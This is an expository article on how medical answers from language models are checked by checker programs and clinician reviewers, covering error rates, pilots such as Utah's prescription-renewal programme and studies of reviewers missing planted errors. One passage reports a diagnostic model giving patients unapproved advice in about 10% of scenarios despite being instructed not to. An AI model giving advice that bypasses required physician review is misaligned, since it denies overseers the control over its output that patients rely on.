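# Checking medical answers from language models before they are used: human reviewers and checker models

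## What a check on a medical answer has to catch

Large language models now answer patients' medical questions, draft doctors' replies to messages and suggest treatments. Some of their answers contain errors that could hurt patients. Before anyone acts on an answer, a clinic can have it checked by a clinician, by a second program that compares it with medical sources, or by both.

Suppose a family doctor asks a model how to treat a 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection, and it recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses this order as a sample item in a large test of medical advice from language models. The order would suit many women with her infection, but it doesn't suit this patient because she has poor kidney function. Nitrofurantoin works in the urine and gets there through the kidneys.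 When they filter badly, too little of the drug reaches the bladder and more of it stays in the blood, where it can do harm.

### Where a check can stand

The model that writes the answer is the generator, and a second model or program, the checker, can judge the answer before the doctor uses it. A typical checker breaks the answer into claims, which are single statements that are true or false by themselves. In the example, the claims are that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections, that the dose is 100 mg twice a day, and that the course lasts five days. The checker compares each claim with a knowledge base of medical sources, such as guidelines, drug labels, trial records or a graph of medical facts, and labels it supported, contradicted or not covered. It may well label all three claims supported and let the answer through. To stop the answer, the checker would need the patient's latest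 kidney result and the part of the drug label about kidney function, which none of the claims mention.

A reviewer is a person, usually a clinician, who reads the answer and can approve, edit or reject it. Here the reviewer is most likely the doctor who asked, and she may not remember the kidney result. If the patient had asked through a hospital's message portal, a nurse could have read the draft before it went out. Some clinics may want to send a reviewer only the answers that the checker cannot clear, which is called escalation. Reviewers also miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Residual error is what is still wrong in the released answers after every check.

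Generator and checker can both use retrieval, the fetching of documents from a knowledge base. The generator can retrieve passages before writing and base its answer on them (retrieval-augmented generation), and the checker can retrieve evidence afterward to test the answer. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes a check of the second kind done by hand. The answer, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, addressed an imaginary 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can damage a fetus, and thinks she may be pregnant. Three pharmacists, one of them an author, searched Google and the medical database PubMed for evidence on each of 16 claims in the answer, which took 18 minutes on average. GPT-4o checked the same answer in 42 seconds. Retrieval will not catch an error if generator and checker fetch the same faulty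 page, because the answer will agree with it.

These checks apply to one answer at the moment of use. Testing a model before launch may involve similar tools, but it estimates how many bad answers to expect and can't identify which ones will be bad. For one such test, NOHARM, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases from written consultations between general doctors and specialists at Stanford and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in them. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from harmful to necessary. A grading program then matched each model's advice against the list. The program agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.80 for the program and 0.78 among physicians, where 1 is perfect). But the program had an answer key, and a checker in a clinic has none for the patient's case, so the program's score can't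 be used to estimate the checker's accuracy.

### What each kind of error takes to catch

Most schemes for classifying errors start from hallucination, meaning generated content that is false or unsupported by the sources or the patient's record. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, group hallucinations by cause and form, from fabricated sources to broken chains of reasoning. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, describe an existing scheme that groups them by what the false text conflicts with: the user's input, the rest of the answer, or medical knowledge. Someone building a check needs to group errors slightly differently, by what the check must have available to catch them.

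Invented facts are the easiest errors to catch, at least in principle. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Penmerol", a recommended drug that does not exist and so would not appear in a complete list of medicines. Invented references can be caught the same way, and they are common. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on that skin disease were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so those answers had none to look up. An empty search is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a real drug that is too new to be on the list gets the same "not covered" result as an invented one.

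A false statement about a real drug or disease takes more work to catch, because the checker has to find the relevant passage and recognise that it contradicts the statement. Basu and Huynh give the example of an answer that aspirin is contraindicated in a heart attack, although it is a standard treatment.

Outdated advice was once correct, so a checker whose knowledge base still holds the superseded guideline will mark the advice as supported. Catching this error requires dated documents and someone to keep the knowledge base current.

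Omissions are harder to catch, because the answer contains no statement to look up. In the isotretinoin case, the pharmacists rated 13 of the 16 claims true and the other three mostly true. But the answer understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy and was unclear about when to stop the drug, which was the most urgent point. An early passage advised the woman to stop after a positive pregnancy test, while the conclusion advised her to stop at once. GPT-4o was asked to look for inconsistencies and missed this one. Catching an omission requires a list of what a good answer contains, and rating that list for NOHARM's 100 cases took a panel of 29 physicians. Omissions may also cluster by topic. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4, gives GPT-5.2 a 0 on several scenarios and a 4 on one in its harm-reduction group.

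That leaves advice that is right in general but wrong for this patient, like the nitrofurantoin order. Kim and colleagues describe an answer recommending amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and another recommending tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease in a woman 28 weeks pregnant. In both cases the generator had the decisive fact in its input and failed to use it, so a check could catch the error by rereading the question. The nitrofurantoin error is harder to catch if the doctor never entered the kidney result. The check then needs access to a complete patient record, because a medical knowledge base has no information about individual patients.

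### How often the answers are wrong

Published rates run from about one sentence in seventy to half of all answers.

The low figure comes from note-taking. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 turn transcripts of primary care consultations into clinical notes. Two doctors then compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The doctors judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major.

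These rates are per sentence, but a reader acts on a whole note. The 450 notes averaged about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Some of the notes came from prompts that proved inadequate in testing. One of the two best prompts left one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes; the other left two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

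An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* found one of the higher rates of problematic answers from chatbots. In February 2025 the auditors put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that expert raters found 49.6% of the answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The auditors wrote their questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the rate. Open-ended questions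 produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The models tested are also more than a year and a half old.

In 2023 Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients, the kind of reply a clinician is supposed to read before it is sent. Six radiation oncologists judged the drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) the oncologist saw a risk of severe harm from the draft, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, report that clinicians rated drafts from newer models above those from Epic, a maker of health record software. Systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39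 out of 5 for quality, against 2.95 for Epic's drafts. The study did not establish clinical safety, so it does not show whether the 7.1% rate has changed.

NOHARM has the fullest figures for models of 2026. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four retrieval-based tools for clinicians, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The retrieval-based tools had the lowest rates. Advice to do nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics, and the differences between systems are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

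By contrast, *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice or outright contradictions of a guideline in 100 answers from five models, including GPT-5.5, though some answers left out key information.

Much of this spread has to do with what the model is asked to do. A model writing a note has the whole consultation to work from, whereas NOHARM uses cases on which a doctor wanted a specialist's help, and patient education covers familiar topics. Results also depend on how much information the model is given. ScienceAlert reports on a study in which 21 models failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, but reached over 90% accuracy once they had examination and laboratory findings. Finally, error rates depend on what counts as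 an error. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four models, and raters found 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic but, as *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) notes, only 5% to 13% unsafe. A clinic has to measure its own generator on its own questions, because it cannot assume that any of these rates apply to it.

In the two most detailed studies, most of the serious errors were omissions. Asgari and colleagues found that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%). In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

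### Counting a check's hits and misses

Three measures describe how well a check separates wrong answers from sound ones. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it catches. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it lets through. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Computing these measures requires human labels, which are judgements by clinicians or trained annotators about which answers were wrong. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

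| | Wrong answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Let through | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 80%, and passes 855 of the 950 correct ones, a specificity of 90%. Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers are wrong, a positive predictive value of about 30%, so reviewers will find nothing wrong in about seven in ten of the answers they check. If they correct every wrong answer that was flagged and introduce no errors into the others, ten wrong answers remain among the 1,000, and the residual error falls from 5% to 1%.

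Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the generator's error rate as well as on the check. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 72% of flags are correct when the generator errs in 24.6% of answers, the worst rate in NOHARM, but only 19% are correct when it errs in 2.9%, the best rate. A clinic that switches to a better generator and keeps its old checker will therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

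The counts also depend on what kinds of errors the wrong answers contain. If four in five of the 50 are wrong only because they leave something out, a checker that judges only the claims an answer makes can catch at most ten, a sensitivity of 20%. NOHARM's proportions suggest a similar ceiling for severe errors. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because an answer can both omit one thing and misstate another, and because the strict grader inflated the number of omissions. A developer who tests the same checker on a collection of false claims could still report a sensitivity of 90%, but that figure would not measure whether the checker catches omissions such as the missing folic acid.

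## Arranging human review

A deployer has to decide who reads the model's answer, and whether that person reads it before or after somebody acts on it. Hospitals, companies and one US state have tried five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reads | When | What the reader can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reply to a patient | The clinician who answers the message | Before sending | Every word, or discard the draft |
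| Asker checks alone | The clinician who asked | On receiving the answer | Only what she does next |
| Delayed sign-off | A physician outside the conversation | After the model's interview, before any advice | The clinical note and the message to the patient |
| Rating after release | Invited physicians | After clinicians have had the answer | Answers that later readers get |
| Staged withdrawal | Physicians working with the company | Before release at first, later afterwards | At first, whether the answer goes out |

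### Editing a draft before sending it

Several large US health systems use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. The clinician sees the patient's message with the draft below it. One button opens the draft for editing and another opens a blank reply. The tool is part of the health record software, so the clinician can look up the patient's results while editing.

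In the pilots so far, clinicians left most of the drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems, all using GPT-4 inside Epic's software. Three of the seven measured how often clinicians started from the draft, and the rates were 12% (in a pilot with more than 21,000 drafts), 17.5% and 20%. In the 17.5% pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Use in that pilot rose to 35.8% in a follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. Nurses may find the drafts more useful, since in the 12% pilot they were more likely than other staff to recommend the tool.

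The drafts have not clearly saved time. In the pilot with 20% use, the 162 clinicians spent as long as before reading messages and writing replies. Another pilot compared 10,679 replies from physicians who had the drafts and colleagues who did not. Those with drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. They tended to keep the pleasantries and rewrite the substance. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the clinicians in that pilot edited the drafts to remove inaccuracies or suggestions to book an appointment.

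Clinicians like the tool better than these timings would suggest. In the 162-clinician pilot, their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. In another pilot, 72% of those surveyed thought the drafts could reduce their mental load, though only 41% thought they could reduce time spent on the inbox. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar results across 35 studies published up to 2025, with little use in live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings.

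Low use of the drafts gives some protection, because a clinician who starts from a blank page is less likely to pass on a draft's mistakes. But the share of unused drafts is a poor measure of errors caught, since clinicians also complained about tone and irrelevant content. The pilots also tested an older model. Cao and colleagues found that raters preferred drafts from newer models to Epic's, so clinicians may now keep more of the text and need to read it more carefully.

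### When the clinician who asked is the only reviewer

A doctor who asks a chatbot a question on her own phone is usually the only person who reads the answer. She sees the text and any references included, and nobody else will know if she acts on an error.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free applications on personal devices. They asked it for possible diagnoses in unclear cases, for doses and for alternatives to a drug. Most had come across hallucinations, including fabricated references.

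The trainees checked answers by comparing them with guidelines and reference works, opening the cited sources, or questioning the model further. They also relied heavily on what they already knew. One said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." This reliance is the main weakness of the arrangement, because doctors often ask about what they know least well. Nine of the 17 used the model partly to confirm a view they had already formed, which is safer because they could compare the answer with that view.

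Working alone makes the check harder. Seven trainees thought that general practitioners were more open to influence because they had no colleague at hand to argue with, and three admitted that an answer had nearly swayed them too much. These are self-reports from a small group of volunteers, so they can't show how often a bad answer gets through. Having the doctor check alone needs no extra staff, but it takes the doctor's time. Four of the trainees valued the model because it sped up their decisions, and careful checking offsets some of that gain.

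### Signing off after the model has interviewed the patient

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's test of a guardrailed version of AMIE, the company's research system for diagnostic conversations. The model asks the patient about symptoms and history but is instructed not to give individual medical advice. It then prepares a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a management plan and a message to the patient. A physician who was not part of the conversation reviews this material later, and the patient gets advice only after the physician approves it.

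The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios in a randomised virtual clinical examination, the kind in which actors play patients. They compared it with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same arrangement, with advice held back for later review.

Raters judged the model's diagnoses and plans more appropriate and accurate than those of either the physicians or the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They also rated the notes and patient messages from the physician's review higher. The model withheld individual advice in 90.0% of cases, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians. In the other 10%, about six of the 60 scenarios, the patient received some advice that no reviewer had approved.

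The interviews also had gaps. The model scored 64.2% on eliciting red-flag symptoms, the warning signs of serious disease, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. A physician who signs off later has only the record of the interview. If nobody asked about a warning sign, she has to notice the omission after the patient has left the conversation.

The comparison is also limited because clinicians normally advise patients as they talk to them, and this study asked them not to. It shows that the model did better at a divided job designed by Google's researchers, but not whether dividing the job is safer than an ordinary consultation. Dividing it lets the physician read the finished case when it suits her, but the patient has to wait until she does.

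### Rating answers after release

Doximity, an American network for physicians, invites physicians to review the answers its tool Doximity Ask (formerly DoxGPT) gives to clinical questions. The review programme, PeerCheck, aims to cover the most frequently asked questions. According to the launch post, Doximity's *PeerCheck™*, reviewers evaluate and improve the answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias. Doximity says on its product page that more than 11,000 physicians take part. It explains in a technical post that its engineers combine the reviews with grading criteria written by physicians and with automated verifiers.

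Even a large group of reviewers may not read most of the answers. iatroX's *Why Clinical AI Still Needs Human Review*, a blog post from a competitor, notes that readers can see which physician reviewed an answer, but that the vast majority of live questions will be answered without individual review. In those cases the clinician who asked is again the only reviewer, and the rating programme takes none of her time because it plays no part in checking that answer.

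PeerCheck suits questions that many doctors ask in the same form, such as the usual dose of nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection, because one careful review can serve every later reader. PeerCheck is a poor fit when a doctor needs an answer that afternoon about one patient, such as a 78-year-old with failing kidneys.

### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah is testing whether physicians can review fewer of a model's decisions as evidence of safety builds up. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose program renews existing prescriptions. The program can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, then either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

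In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, a physician reads every request before the pharmacy receives a prescription. Sources differ on how long this lasts. When the pilot began, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Drug Topics (2026) says they review the first 250 requests in all. Healthesystems says they review requests from the first 250 patients, then retrospectively review renewals for another 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks a 10% sample, and a third with random sampling.

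With 191 drugs on the list, reviewing 250 requests in total would cover fewer than two per drug on average, too few to reveal a safety problem with any one drug. Reviewing 250 per class would reveal much more. Even then, if reviewers found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level.

By October 2026 the state had not moved Doctronic past phase one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from that month, says that a doctor must still approve every renewal the program recommends. Before launch, Doctronic's own data showed its program matching doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of the pilot, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with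 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first. The program referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overcautious.

The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of the standard the Utah Department of Commerce set for a similar pilot by another company, Legion. In that pilot, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

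In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed to the physician who reviews every refill. That argument holds only for phase one, and it depends on what the physician sees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot's dispensing records, which list the drugs a patient has collected, with a full health record. The full record may also contain kidney results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a specialist's note that the patient should stop the drug.

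The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, and that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew drugs on limited information. It also argued that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for the diuretic chlorthalidone, and current laboratory values for certain blood thinners. These proposals weaken its claim that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most.

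Utah has since applied the staged approach to new prescriptions. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's program has prescribed eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then checks at least 10% once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The quota is smaller than Doctronic's, but acne creams are also likely to do less harm than the drugs in Doctronic's pilot. HealthDay also reports that the state kept that pilot and dropped two drugs from its list.

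Neither schedule helps much if the program changes after full review ends. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, who warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it got at the start. A deployer could guard against this by returning to full review whenever the model or the list of drugs changes.

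Phase one has so far given little evidence of time saved, because a physician still has to approve each request. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### Generalist or specialist

A specialist is more likely to know when a plausible answer is wrong, which matters most when no guideline settles the question. A physician named Cohn, who reviews answers for PeerCheck, told Fox Chase Cancer Center that the tool is typically accurate on follow-up for low-risk bladder cancer if it has direct access to the urologists' guidelines. He considered the many questions without clear guidelines harder. A general doctor would often lack the knowledge to judge answers to questions like those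 in NOHARM.

Generalists are easier to find than specialists, and the patient's own doctor or nurse may know things that aren't in the record. Generalists can also spot many serious errors. An experienced nurse could catch many of the mistakes about urgency that Chen and colleagues found in replies to cancer patients. It seems sensible to have the regular care team read routine replies and to send a specialist the questions on which the team would have asked for advice anyway.

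### One reader or two

Physicians often disagree about the same answer, which is a reason to have a second reader. The clinic must also decide what happens when the two disagree, as Utah's Doctronic pilot shows. There, a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raised agreement from 91% to 97%. The second physician did not reread the renewals that the first had approved, so the second reading could only raise the figure.

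Suppose two readers each miss 30% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent. If both must approve an answer, 9% of the wrong answers are released. If one approval is enough, 51% are released, compared with 30% for a single reader. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so requiring two approvals would help less than this example suggests.

A second reader doubles the reading time if she sees every answer. A clinic can instead send her only answers about high-risk drugs, or only those the first reader found difficult. Sending only the difficult ones saves more time, but it gives no protection against errors the first reader didn't notice.

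### All answers or a sample

Clinicians have a chance to stop every dangerous answer only if they review all answers before release. This takes more of their time than any other arrangement, and the time grows with the number of answers.

Reviewing a sample of answers after they have been used helps estimate how often the model goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 renewals go out in a month and five of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and by then the patient may already have taken the drug. Over many months, the same sampling would give a fair estimate of the error rate. PeerCheck focuses on common questions, so each review reaches more readers, but it would not give a fair estimate because errors on rare questions would hardly appear.

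A clinic could also review some kinds of answer fully and others lightly. Kaur and colleagues suggest that routine or administrative messages may need less human scrutiny than complex ones. Their evidence can't yet support such a rule, because the 49 clinicians in their study rated only ten GPT-3.5 replies, and the patient messages were split across six categories, with only one or two messages in each. A message that looks routine may contain an urgent symptom, so a person or a program has to read it before the clinic can treat it as routine.

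### With or without the sources beside the answer

Showing the sources with the answer saves the reviewer a search. The three pharmacists who fact-checked the isotretinoin answer needed 18 minutes on average, far more than a clinician can spend on one portal message. A reviewer with a link to each cited passage can also quickly check whether it exists and whether it concerns the right group of patients.

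Sources give reviewers more to read, however, and drafts have already made some physicians spend longer on each message. A long list of references may also make an answer look better checked than it is. A clinician probably needs no sources for a routine reply about an appointment, but a link to the exact passage is worth including when the answer gives a dose or describes a drug interaction.

A reviewer needs patient information as well as medical references. For an order like the nitrofurantoin one, she needs the patient's latest kidney result on the same screen.

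## How often human reviewers catch errors

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively or consistently. Measured rates of catching errors vary widely. Junior clinicians caught about one in six errors in a chatbot's medical information, while professional transcriptionists removed about nine in ten serious errors in dictated notes.

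### Planted errors in draft replies

Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested how well doctors correct a model's draft replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the method. Twenty practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice on stomach viruses for a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

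At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so the review had a sensitivity of about one third.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent it unedited, but at least 65% missed the error, so at least four edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would count these failed checks as careful reviews.

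In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Biro's team suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made the physicians less watchful. People tend to monitor an automated system less closely the more reliable it is, a pattern known as automation complacency. The team also suggested that some physicians assumed the draft agreed with their own view, stopped considering other diagnoses once they read a plausible one, or were too tired to read closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it also can't be used to estimate how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without one.

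Physicians in a working clinic could catch a larger or smaller share of errors than this. With only 20 physicians, a miss rate of 65% on one draft is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The patients were also fictitious, and a doctor who knows the child or can open her record might do better. But four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a rate of 22%. If physicians grow more complacent as a generator becomes more reliable, they would catch a smaller share of the errors from one that is wrong in 3% of its answers.

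### Junior clinicians and high stakes

A second study in *npj Digital Medicine*, from September 2026, tested whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated patient encounters. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that the clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of participants found none.

The reviewers did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so this result doesn't support the hope that reviewers who miss trivial errors will still catch dangerous ones.

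The detection rate is about half that of Biro's physicians. Experience may explain part of the gap, and Ashoo cautions that the result does not carry over to senior doctors. The trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues relied on their knowledge to notice errors, and a junior clinician has less of that knowledge. The two detection rates also come from different material. Biro's team chose four serious errors in short messages, and some hallucinations in a longer text may be much harder to spot. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much experience helps reviewers catch errors.

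### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Researchers can count corrected errors when the reviewer edits a text. When a doctor instead reads a model's suggestions and then makes her own diagnosis, they can measure how much worse she does if the suggestions are wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues measured this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

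The 44 participants were physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. The 22 physicians in the control group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The other 22 could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Nobody had to read the recommendations, and both groups could also use conventional diagnostic resources.

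Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group that received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The control group also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because the advice for the second group contained errors in only half of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole difference came from the other three, where the share of correct first diagnoses would have fallen by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the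 flawed advice was probably larger.

Even by this estimate, the physicians in Lahore reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where the advice was bad. They did better than the physicians in Biro's experiment, but the tasks were different. A physician in Lahore could diagnose a case correctly without looking at the recommendation, whereas Biro's physicians had to find the error in a draft they had been asked to review.

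The bias was still large after physicians had 20 hours of training. Ashoo writes that training and access to standard medical resources made no difference to it, but the trial can't show this because every physician in both groups had the training and the resources. Physicians without any training might have done worse.

Errors inserted to cause harm may be no easier to notice than other errors. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which physicians often followed deliberately harmful advice and very rarely detected the manipulation.

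### Automation bias or ordinary wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, dispute the conclusion of Qazi's team. They think the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to advice from machines. Doctors may also diagnose worse after a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague, which nobody would call automation bias.

The trial's design supports the objection. Both groups had ChatGPT, and only the quality of its recommendations differed. To show that physicians gave a machine too much credit, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a group that read the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name. The trial also had no group without advice, so it could not show whether physicians do worse with flawed recommendations than with none.

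Before the trial in *Trust or Verify?* began, Akhtar (2025) registered it and stated that a larger gap between the groups' scores would indicate stronger automation bias. By that rule, any harm from wrong advice counts as automation bias, whatever its cause.

Qazi's team can reply that the physicians chose to use the advice, knew from their training that language models make mistakes, and had other resources at hand. Relying on a wrong recommendation in those conditions does suggest too little scrutiny. But doctors also choose to consult colleagues, knowing that colleagues make mistakes, so the voluntary design doesn't settle the dispute.

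The loss in accuracy is the same under either reading, but the cause matters to a clinic choosing a remedy. Warnings about the weaknesses of language models should help if physicians trust machines in particular too much. If any plausible false statement would mislead them equally, such warnings may do little, and the physicians need independent information that contradicts the false statement.

The same objection applies to Biro's result. A physician who sends a draft with outdated vaccine advice may have trusted the draft too readily, or may not have known that the guidance had changed. In the second case, she would also have missed the error if a human assistant had written the draft.

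### What editors achieved with dictated notes

The evidence that human review can work well is older than today's language models. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, report that the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after two different groups of people reviewed them. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI note-taking, cites these figures.

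Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers played each recording repeatedly, at different speeds, to make their own transcript, then compared the software's text, the edited text and the signed note with that transcript. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that the error could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care.

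| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and the physicians then reduced it by about half, from 41 to 21. These are net figures, because an editor can also introduce errors. A clinician who reviews an AI draft does the physician's part, usually without a transcriptionist correcting the draft first. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is therefore a poor guide to what she can achieve alone.

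The physicians received only the errors that a professional editor had already missed, which were probably the hardest to find. They cut clinically significant errors by 49% and other errors by 27%, whereas the junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were high. The 49% is a rough estimate because there were only 41 significant errors.

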